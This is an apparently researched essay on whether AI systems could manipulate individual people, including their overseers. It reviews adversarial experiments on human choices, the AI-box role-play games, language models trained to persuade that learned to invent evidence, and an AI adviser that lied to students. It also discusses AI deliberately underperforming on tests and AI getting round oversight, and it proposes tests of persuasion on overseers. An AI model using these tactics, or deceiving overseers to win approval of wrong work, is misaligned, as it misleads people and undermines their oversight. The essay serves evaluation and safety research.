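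Sohl-Dickstein (2023), another of the researchers on the cat-and-truck study, said in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that targeted manipulation of people was one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. The image results give that fear only modest support.

### Misheard speech and brain activity

Speech is easier to disrupt. In the McGurk effect, someone who hears "baa" while watching a speaker mouth "vaa" may hear "vaa" or even "gaa". Guan and Valiant (2019) studied how much ordinary speech is vulnerable to this in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*. They sampled 200 common words, found 147 containing sounds that seemed vulnerable, and dubbed each over a video of someone saying a slightly different word. Twenty people misheard 24.8% of the dubbed words, compared with 10.0% when they heard only the audio.

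The illusion also worked in sentences. Guan and Valiant picked 32 promising sentences from a random sample of 300 in the novel *Little Women* and tested them on about 1,200 people online. The error rate was 32.8% with the mismatched video and 13.4% with the original. One listener heard "I'll tell you some day" as "I'll tell you Sunday", and another heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates".

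This is good evidence that weaknesses in human perception can be common in everyday material, not just in a few famous illusions. But the video mostly garbled what people heard, and an attacker would need much more precision to replace one instruction with another.

Tuckute and colleagues (2024) recorded the brain activity of people reading 1,000 varied sentences, and used a GPT language model to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to each one. They then used the model to pick new sentences that should raise or lower that activity, and these had the predicted effects in new participants. The response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. The search found text that changed activity in the language areas, which is very different from a magic phrase of the kind Christiano imagined.

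### An adversary trained on a model of human choices

The most direct attempt to steer behaviour by adversarial search is *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). The method has three steps:

1. Record how people perform a simple task under normal conditions, and train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones.
2. Train a second network, the adversary, to steer the simulated person towards a goal. The adversary can practise hundreds of thousands of times, because the simulation never gets tired or suspicious.
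3. Let the adversary loose on new people. In two of the three tasks, the simulation follows each person's choices and keeps the adversary informed, so the adversary can adapt to that person.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | New people tested | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which square would pay on each trial | 157 | 70% of choices were of the target square | 50% if people had no preference |
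| Pressing a key or holding back | The order of the trials | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Trust game | How much money to return | 209 | Significantly higher earnings for the adversary | A partner who returned random amounts |

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and earned one cent for each smiling face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not favor one by giving it more rewards. There was no control group with an ordinary schedule of rewards. The 50% is what one would expect if people had no preference between two squares with the same number of rewards.

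The adversary succeeded by controlling which rewards people saw. It first rewarded the target square often, until the person chose it consistently. It then rewarded that square only occasionally, which was enough to keep the person choosing it and saved rewards for later. Meanwhile, it used up the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose it. If a person has a 90% chance of choosing the left square, they have only a 10% chance of seeing a reward placed on the right. If the adversary placed all 25 of the right square's rewards on such trials, the person would find only two or three of them on average.

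When someone tried the other square, the adversary briefly increased the rewards on the target to win them back. It also exploited the tendency of some simulated people to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. It placed one of the unwanted rewards on the other square for the next trial, when they were likely to be back on the target.

People who chose the target square were responding sensibly to what they had seen. The adversary misled them by selecting what they saw, much as an adviser can mislead someone by mentioning only the true facts that favour one side. Its tactics depended on what it had trained against. An adversary trained on simulated people got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target 55% of the time, while one trained on that algorithm got it to do so 73% of the time.

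The second task had 350 trials. People had to press a key on 90% of them and hold back on the rest. The adversary tended to put more of the hold-back trials towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. It caused about two extra errors per person, although in this task it received no information about how that person was responding.

In the trust game, people received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible started with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner that returned random amounts, but that is a low standard because a competent human swindler probably would too. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary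 to equalise the two players' earnings and tested it on 155 people. It narrowed the gap, so the method can also serve benign goals.

The adversaries did this by controlling rewards, repayments or the order of trials, without using text. At each step they had only a handful of options. A search over messages would have far more, and a wrong prediction about one reply could spoil the rest of the conversation.

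### Who is easiest to steer

George, Iyer and colleagues later tried to explain such effects with a simpler model of the person in *Attractor Inversion* (2026). They studied the same two kinds of task, choosing between two options and pressing or holding back, using networks with only four internal units, which are small enough to analyse in full. They conclude that the adversary changes the preference that people drift back to, rather than nudging them one trial at a time.

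In the choice task, the resting preference for one option after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these are log-odds, the chance of choosing that option rose from about 44% to 75%. About 36% of people resisted, and they had started out nearly indifferent between the options. Baseline preference also predicted susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60.

If that result holds up, it would help attackers decide whom to manipulate and defenders decide whom to protect. But if George and colleagues measured susceptibility as the change from each person's baseline, some of the correlation is inevitable, because people who start further from the target have further to move.

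In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to an AI adviser, a setting closer to an overseer's. The adviser used a learned model of trust to decide when to lie to teams of three students answering trivia questions. It lowered their scores even though they came to distrust it.

### Why these effects fall short of control

In nearly all these experiments, participants had no reason to resist. For example, someone asked which of two photographs of a vase looks more like a cat has no opinion to defend, and someone earning a cent per smiling face loses almost nothing by choosing the left square too often. The adversaries changed a perception, a reflex or a weak preference. None of them made a person adopt a belief the adversary had chosen or do something they opposed.

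The adversaries also had unusual power over their targets' surroundings. In the choice task, everything people knew about the squares came from the adversary. An AI that controls which test results an overseer sees would have some of this power, but one that can only send messages would not.

The experiments show that a search against an imperfect model of people can find tactics that work on new people, including ones nobody thought of in advance. This bears on the worst case, but the experiments don't show how much further such a search could go with text.

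### One person who intends to refuse

A more direct test is to pick someone who has said they will refuse, and try to change their mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of AI, did this in a series of role-playing games beginning in 2002. He wanted to answer people who thought they could safely keep a dangerous AI locked in a computer. Yudkowsky played the AI, and a volunteer played the guard who could let it out. They typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The guard had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI for any reason, and Yudkowsky could not offer any real-world reward.

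Yudkowsky played the first two games for token sums, and both guards released him. He then played three more for thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so the results are almost no evidence of how persuasion works. Outsiders can't tell whether the guards found an argument convincing, got tired, or decided that losing would draw useful attention to the dangers of AI. Releasing an imaginary AI also does no harm. The games show that a few confident people changed their minds, and that two others did not even though Yudkowsky had already won three times.

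Yudkowsky suggested setting up a prediction market, where people bet on a future event, and having one person promise to settle it as "no" unless an AI persuaded them to settle it as "yes". In 2025, a newsletter writer for Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, ran this test mostly in public, with the site's users in place of the AI. He promised to try very hard to settle the market as "no", and later said he would have put the chance of being persuaded at about 20%.

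A couple of hundred people traded in the market, and many tried to influence the newsletter writer. Some threatened to give him bad ratings or to eat large amounts of meat to spite vegans. Others offered cat pictures. One man wrote to him every day, alternating between aggressive and friendly messages that looked partly AI-written, and then met him in person. This man also had a side bet with his son, and said the result would become family lore. On the last day, several users pledged donations to charity totaling about $4,000, though the newsletter writer guessed that about half of that might have gone to charity anyway. He settled the market as "yes" and gave most of the credit to the man who had written every day.

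This is an unusual record of many attempts to persuade one person, in which the persuaders could tell from his replies what was working. He eventually went against a stated intention. But he had volunteered, and he didn't want to be completely unpersuadable because that would have made the experiment pointless. He had also let people know that $10,000 in donations would be enough. The pledges changed his decision more than his beliefs, and the decision did him little harm beyond some guilt.

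Other traders were pressing him to hold firm, and he noticed that each side's efforts made the other try harder. One volunteer giving in to a crowd with money is very weak evidence of how a different person would respond to text alone.

### Training on simulated listeners

Months of attempts on real people are expensive, but researchers can instead use one language model as the persuader and another as the listener. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model acted as the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model acted as the juror and, after each of three exchanges, reported the probability that it would convict.

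Wei and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward was the rise in the juror's probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The table shows the average rise for a stubborn juror whose probability started at 10%.

| Prosecutor | Before training | After training |
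|---|---|---|
| Model with 4 billion parameters | 49 points | 86 points |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 37 points | 86 points |

After only 100 rounds of training, both models could move a juror from 90% in favour of acquittal to about 96% in favour of conviction. The number of claims they invented against the stubborn juror rose from about one per trial to more than six. They also invented claims more often in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and discussing nutrition.

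Wei and colleagues rewarded changes in belief, not lying itself. Invented evidence was one of the tactics most strongly associated with such changes, but so were some honest tactics, such as appeals to logic. The most effective remedy they tried combined advice on acceptable tactics, some training on honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

These are very large gains in persuasion, but a human juror might not respond the same way. For example, the trained models used the phrase "I urge you to update your belief", which could work well on a language model instructed to report its belief as a number but would sound odd to most people. The model juror also had no way to investigate the invented evidence, whereas a person in court would hear from the defence.

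Persuasion training has produced much smaller gains in tests on people. In the British experiments on political issues, choosing each reply with a model trained on earlier conversations added at most a few points. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested trained models on 835 people and found that a final stage of training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03 SD. Neither project trained its models against simulated listeners, so these results don't show whether the gains in the Old Bailey experiment would carry over to people.

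Earlier experiments suggest that how well this carries over to people depends on how closely the simulated listener resembles them. Dezfouli's adversary got simulated people to choose the target square 76% of the time and real people 70%. But pictures made to fool ordinary image classifiers had very little effect on human viewers until researchers switched to networks that respond more like human vision. Language models can imitate human conversation very well, but different arguments may persuade them than persuade people. Researchers could test this by measuring how well the same prosecutor persuades human jurors before and after its training.

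## Why the worst case remains unmeasured

No experiment has measured how far the most effective input could move a given person. One obstacle is mathematical, because even a perfect comparison between two groups leaves the effects on individuals largely unknown. The others are practical, and researchers could remove some of them.

### How much one comparison leaves open

Suppose that 40% of people support a proposal without seeing a message and 42% support it after seeing one. Each person belongs to one of four groups, but nobody can observe which. Some people would support the proposal either way, some would oppose it either way, a share w would support it only if they saw the message, and a share d would support it only if they did not.

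The 40% in the control group is made up of people who would support the proposal either way and people whom the message would have driven away. The 42% in the treatment group is made up of people who would support it either way and people whom the message won over. Subtracting the first from the second gives

w − d = 2%

The share driven away can't be below zero, so the message won over at least 2% of people. A message can only drive away people who would otherwise have been supporters, so the share driven away can't be above 40%, and the message won over at most 42%. The table shows three of the possibilities.

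| | Support either way | Won over | Driven away | Oppose either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supporters driven away | 40% | 2% | 0% | 58% |
| A quarter of supporters driven away | 30% | 12% | 10% | 48% |
| All supporters driven away | 0% | 42% | 40% | 18% |

Every row gives 40% support without the message and 42% with it. A larger sample would make those two figures more precise but would not help tell the rows apart. We know from experience with leaflets, not from the experiment, that the last row is absurd for an ordinary leaflet. More generally, if support is C without the message and T with it, w is at least T − C (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of T and 100% − C.

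Researchers can narrow the range if they can predict how people would answer without the message. Suppose people are split evenly between two parties, and the message raises support from 78% to 80% in the first and from 2% to 4% in the second. The overall figures are still 40% and 42%. But the message can have won over at most 22% of the first party, because the rest already agreed, and at most 4% of the second, because only 4% ended up as supporters. Averaging those limits gives 13%, so the message won over between 2% and 13% of people overall.

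Asking people for their view just before they see the message narrows the range further if the control group's answers hardly change in the meantime. Experiments with conversations can therefore show more about individuals than experiments with leaflets, but only how each person responded to one conversation.

### Fifty messages with identical averages

Worst-case manipulability also depends on whether different messages work on the same people. Suppose researchers test fifty messages, each on a separate random group. Each message asks for something that nobody would do unprompted, and each persuades 2% of its group.

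If each message works on a different 2% of people, everyone has a message that works on them, since 50 × 2% = 100%. If all fifty work on the same 2%, the other 98% resist all of them. If the results are independent, about 64% of people have at least one message that works, by the same calculation as for fifty phishing emails. Each experiment would measure 2% in all three cases, so someone who read every paper on the subject still couldn't tell whether everyone was vulnerable or hardly anyone was.

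Even if every person has a weakness, an adversary still has to find it. If someone responds to just one of the fifty messages and the adversary tries them in random order, success will take 25.5 attempts on average, and the person may stop listening well before that. An adversary who can tell from the replies which messages came closer to working will need fewer attempts.

### Repeated messages and uneven effects

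Researchers could measure the overlap by sending several messages to the same people. If 10,000 people each received two of the fifty messages and both messages worked on the same 2%, 200 people would respond to both. If the responses were independent, about four people would, and if the messages worked on entirely different people, nobody would. Researchers could easily identify the first case but could barely distinguish the other two. In the large phishing trials, the results were closer to independence than to the pattern a small gullible minority would produce.

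Persuasion is harder to test in this way because the first message can change how someone responds to the second. A person who has already changed their mind can't be persuaded again, and one who has refused several times may be tired, suspicious or half convinced. Researchers can randomize the order of the messages to help estimate these effects. They can also use a new goal each time, such as a different petition, so that people who were persuaded earlier can still be tested.

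A test of a single message can also give some sign that the message affects people differently. If it moved everyone by the same amount, answers in the treatment group would be as spread out as in the control group, so a clear difference in spread means that some people moved more than others. But effects can differ even when the spread is the same. Suppose half the people would answer 40 on a 100-point scale and half would answer 60, and the message makes them swap places. The mean and the spread stay the same, although half the people have moved up 20 points and half have moved down 20.

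If answers in both groups have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anywhere from 0 to 50 points. For yes-or-no answers, the standard deviation within each group adds no information because it depends only on the share who say yes.

Tracking individuals through a conversation can reveal differences that an average hides. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a claim, such as that social media make people stupid, with OpenAI's GPT-5. The model argued against each person's starting view, and people rated their agreement after every message. The researchers sorted 84 of these records into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved by an average of about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the 40 in the other moved by about 44. The overall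 average of about 23 points is far from the average for either group. Most of the large shifts came early in the conversation and then partly reversed.

These results are good evidence that an average can hide large differences, but they don't show that there are two kinds of people. The sorting method divides the records into however many groups the researchers choose, and each person had only one conversation about one claim. Someone who wasn't persuaded might have been persuaded on another subject or by a different argument.

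### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose that an AI tries to talk 300 people into something and all of them refuse. If its true success rate is p, the chance that n people in a row refuse is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. With 300 people, the upper limit is about 1%.

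| People tested, all of whom refuse | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A developer with 1,000 overseers could get this clean result and still employ about ten people who would give in. A success rate of one in 10,000 would still be a serious problem for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and ruling it out would take about 30,000 refusals without a success.

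The limit also applies only to people like those tested, and only to the same request from the same adversary. It doesn't cover a stronger model, or even the same model after it has learned from 300 refusals.

Experiments can only put a lower bound on worst-case manipulability. A success proves that an adversary can move a particular person that far, but no number of failures can rule out that a better attempt would have worked. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes suggests using as a lower bound what the most charismatic humans could achieve with a lot of information about the target and a lot of time together. Barnes expected this to be quite high, but researchers haven't measured it well either.

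### Practical obstacles

Research ethics prevents experiments from causing the outcomes people worry about most. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm is indefensible, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research principles. They invented the investment funds, supplements and charities in their study, and stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look the charities up. Participants could lose at most a bonus of a few dollars. Afterwards, they watched a video explaining the deception and took a compulsory quiz on it. Someone who stakes a $1 bonus on a fund because an AI recommended it might not move their pension for the same reason.

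Volunteers also know they are in a study, and probably assume that somebody has checked it for safety. That could make them more willing to go along with a strange request than they would be elsewhere, or more alert to tricks, so it is hard to say which way the results are biased.

A model's safeguards can make it look less capable than it is. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in restrictions on health topics made their model duller and less flexible in conversations about supplements, where its results were weakest. Someone who removed those restrictions might get a more persuasive model, but outside researchers usually can't test a model without them.

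Feedback on lasting beliefs is slow. Someone who wants to create a belief that lasts a month has to wait a month to see whether they succeeded, which allows only twelve rounds of improvement a year. An adversary could instead rely on what people say right after a conversation, but would then select for polite agreement as well as real persuasion. Barnes points out that follow-up surveys are possible, and that tracking opinions will get easier once people talk regularly with the same AI. A company that runs a popular chatbot could therefore solve this problem sooner than academic researchers. Slow feedback barely protects an overseer, because an adversary may learn within minutes whether the overseer approves.

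Simulated people would solve several of these problems if they behaved like real ones. Moore and colleagues found that when a language model is just told to play the listener, its stated views do not shift the way people's do. For example, its views moved about 8 points towards the position of a deliberately naive persuader. The choice of simulation also affected which AI persuaders appeared best. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two behave differently in conversation.

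Moore and colleagues built a more realistic simulated listener by giving it a small network of beliefs. For instance, the belief that short videos damage attention makes the belief that social media make people stupid more likely. The system splits each message into claims and calculates how each claim should shift the connected beliefs. A language model then writes the reply. On a 100-point scale of human likeness, the system's conversations scored 81, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulation.

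Another language model did the scoring, so the near-tie with real people is weaker evidence than it looks. A simulated listener may also not share people's rare weaknesses, even if it closely copies their ordinary changes of mind. Records of ordinary conversations don't show how someone would respond to a message unlike any that researchers have tried.

Finally, few researchers try many times to influence the same person. An experimenter who wants a precise average learns more from a new participant than from another attempt on the same one, so researchers usually have an incentive to use large samples and single conversations. Dezfouli's adversary did adapt to each person, but it controlled rewards and repayments instead of writing text.

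The cost of repeated attempts is modest by the standards of AI companies. A hundred 15-minute conversations would take each participant 25 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $500 per person, or $150,000 for 300 people.

### What companies and public bodies assess

Of the institutions considered here, Google has published the most explicit threshold for harmful manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and if those changes are likely to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without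 generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

The company also sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses this threshold, the company looks more closely and plans how to deal with the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that the model did not reach the alert threshold. The model manipulated people more effectively than material made without AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models. This evidence came from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which compared average rates of change after one conversation.

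Studying single conversations is a reasonable way to look for mass manipulation, but it could easily miss a threat to individuals. If a model could control one person in fifty after a month of effort, such a study would probably not detect it.

The framework also treats manipulation as misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as a way to track abilities that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour. An AI that manipulates its own overseers is a different problem. A separate category for misaligned models comes closer to it, because it covers the ability to get round basic oversight. But for Gemini 3 Pro, the company tested that ability with technical challenges for an AI agent, not with attempts to persuade a person.

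Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assesses harmful manipulation against the critical level and includes testing by independent outside groups. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest framework as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's own judgment, with limited external accountability. The outside testing partly addresses that criticism.

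OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and has since relied on usage rules and misuse investigations. These can catch an influence campaign, but they are not designed to find out what a model could do to one person. OpenAI's old "Critical" level for persuasion was closer to a worst-case standard than Google's level.

The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues explain. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. This focus on harm makes sense for a law, but people testing a model before release can't ethically cause the harm that the definition describes. Akbulut and colleagues instead measure milder outcomes and count manipulative tactics,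 which they consider wrong even when the tactics fail.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has produced some of the best measurements of average effects. Its researchers led the British experiments on 707 political issues, but designed them to find out what makes a model persuasive across many people, so the experiments don't measure the worst case either.

### Tests that would reveal more

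A better test would start with a harmless action that the participant intends to refuse, such as pressing a red button or declaring that 391 is a prime number (it is 17 × 23). The researchers would choose the action at random after recruiting the participant. If the adversary could choose it, it would pick whatever that person was most willing to do, and the test would provide little evidence about whether it could make a particular person do a particular thing. Testing each person on several actions, some trivial and some embarrassing, would help to distinguish a single weakness from something closer to general control.

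Participants should know that an AI will try to change their minds and that it may lie, as in Barnes's imagined test with a 50% success rate. They should also have a reason to resist. For example, each person could start with $200 and lose it by giving in, and researchers could compare the results with those for a $20 stake. If people resist equally often at both stakes, the money is not why they resist. If many give in at $20 but few at $200, the researchers have a rough measure of how much the AI's influence is worth. The AI should not be able to offer money, because the test would then measure bribery as well as persuasion.

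The AI would get many attempts to persuade each person over several weeks. It would keep notes on what had failed and could practice on a simulation built from that person's earlier replies. Participants could leave at any time, and the researchers would report dropouts separately from people who stayed and refused.

A comparison group would receive the same requests just as often, but without any arguments. Some people will press a button out of boredom or curiosity, and the researchers shouldn't credit the AI with those cases. Another group could face a skilled human persuader with the same time and notes as the AI. The researchers could then try each successful message on new people to see whether it works generally or only on one person.

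The report on such a test should give the whole distribution of results, because an average success rate per session would hide whether people were still giving in when the test ended. Suppose that 60 of 300 people have given in by the fifth session and the total is still 60 after the twentieth. That would suggest a vulnerable minority and a majority that this adversary can't persuade. If the total is still rising by ten people a session at the end, the test was too short to show how many would eventually give in.

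Experts need to be tested separately, doing their usual work with their usual tools. A developer could mix some wrong answers into its overseers' workload and instruct an AI to get them approved. Other overseers would see the same answers without any arguments, and the difference in approval rates would be the effect of persuasion. Warning overseers on the day would make them unusually careful, so they could instead agree to unannounced tests when they take the job, as many employees already do with phishing tests. A second team would intercept every wrong approval before anybody acted on it.

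### The case against running them

A successful test would produce a tool for manipulating people. Even if the researchers deleted the AI, others could learn what works from the transcripts and use them to train a better persuader, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with records of earlier conversations.

Weeks of skilled pressure might also harm participants, particularly those prone to delusions or dependence, even if the requested action is trivial. Researchers would have to screen out people at risk, but those may be the people most open to influence, so the test could underestimate the danger to the public.

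Another objection is that the results would mean little. Pressing a red button harms nobody, so a person who gives in may have decided that the experiment was not worth the trouble. If everyone refuses, the developer may advertise its model as safe, even though a better adversary could succeed a year later. The AI might also deliberately underperform to hide its ability. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind considers this possibility in its tests for weapons-related knowledge.

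The worry about creating a dangerous tool is a strong reason not to publish transcripts of successful attacks or train a specialised persuader outside a secure setting, but a weaker reason not to run small, confidential tests of models that companies already intend to sell. Even without such tests, training models on human approval would still amount to an accidental search for persuasive text.

The complaint that experiments test only trivial actions weakens a positive result more than a negative one. If an AI can't get a forewarned person to give up $200 and press a harmless button, it will probably also fail to get that person to do something terrible after the same warning. It might still succeed with someone who hasn't been warned, or by making the terrible act look innocent.

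Tests on overseers avoid much of this difficulty because they measure the action that matters. Approving a wrong answer is a realistic failure of oversight, and it does no damage if a second team catches it. These tests would also be useful to a developer that doesn't believe near-total control is possible, since they would detect overseers approving bad work for much more ordinary reasons.
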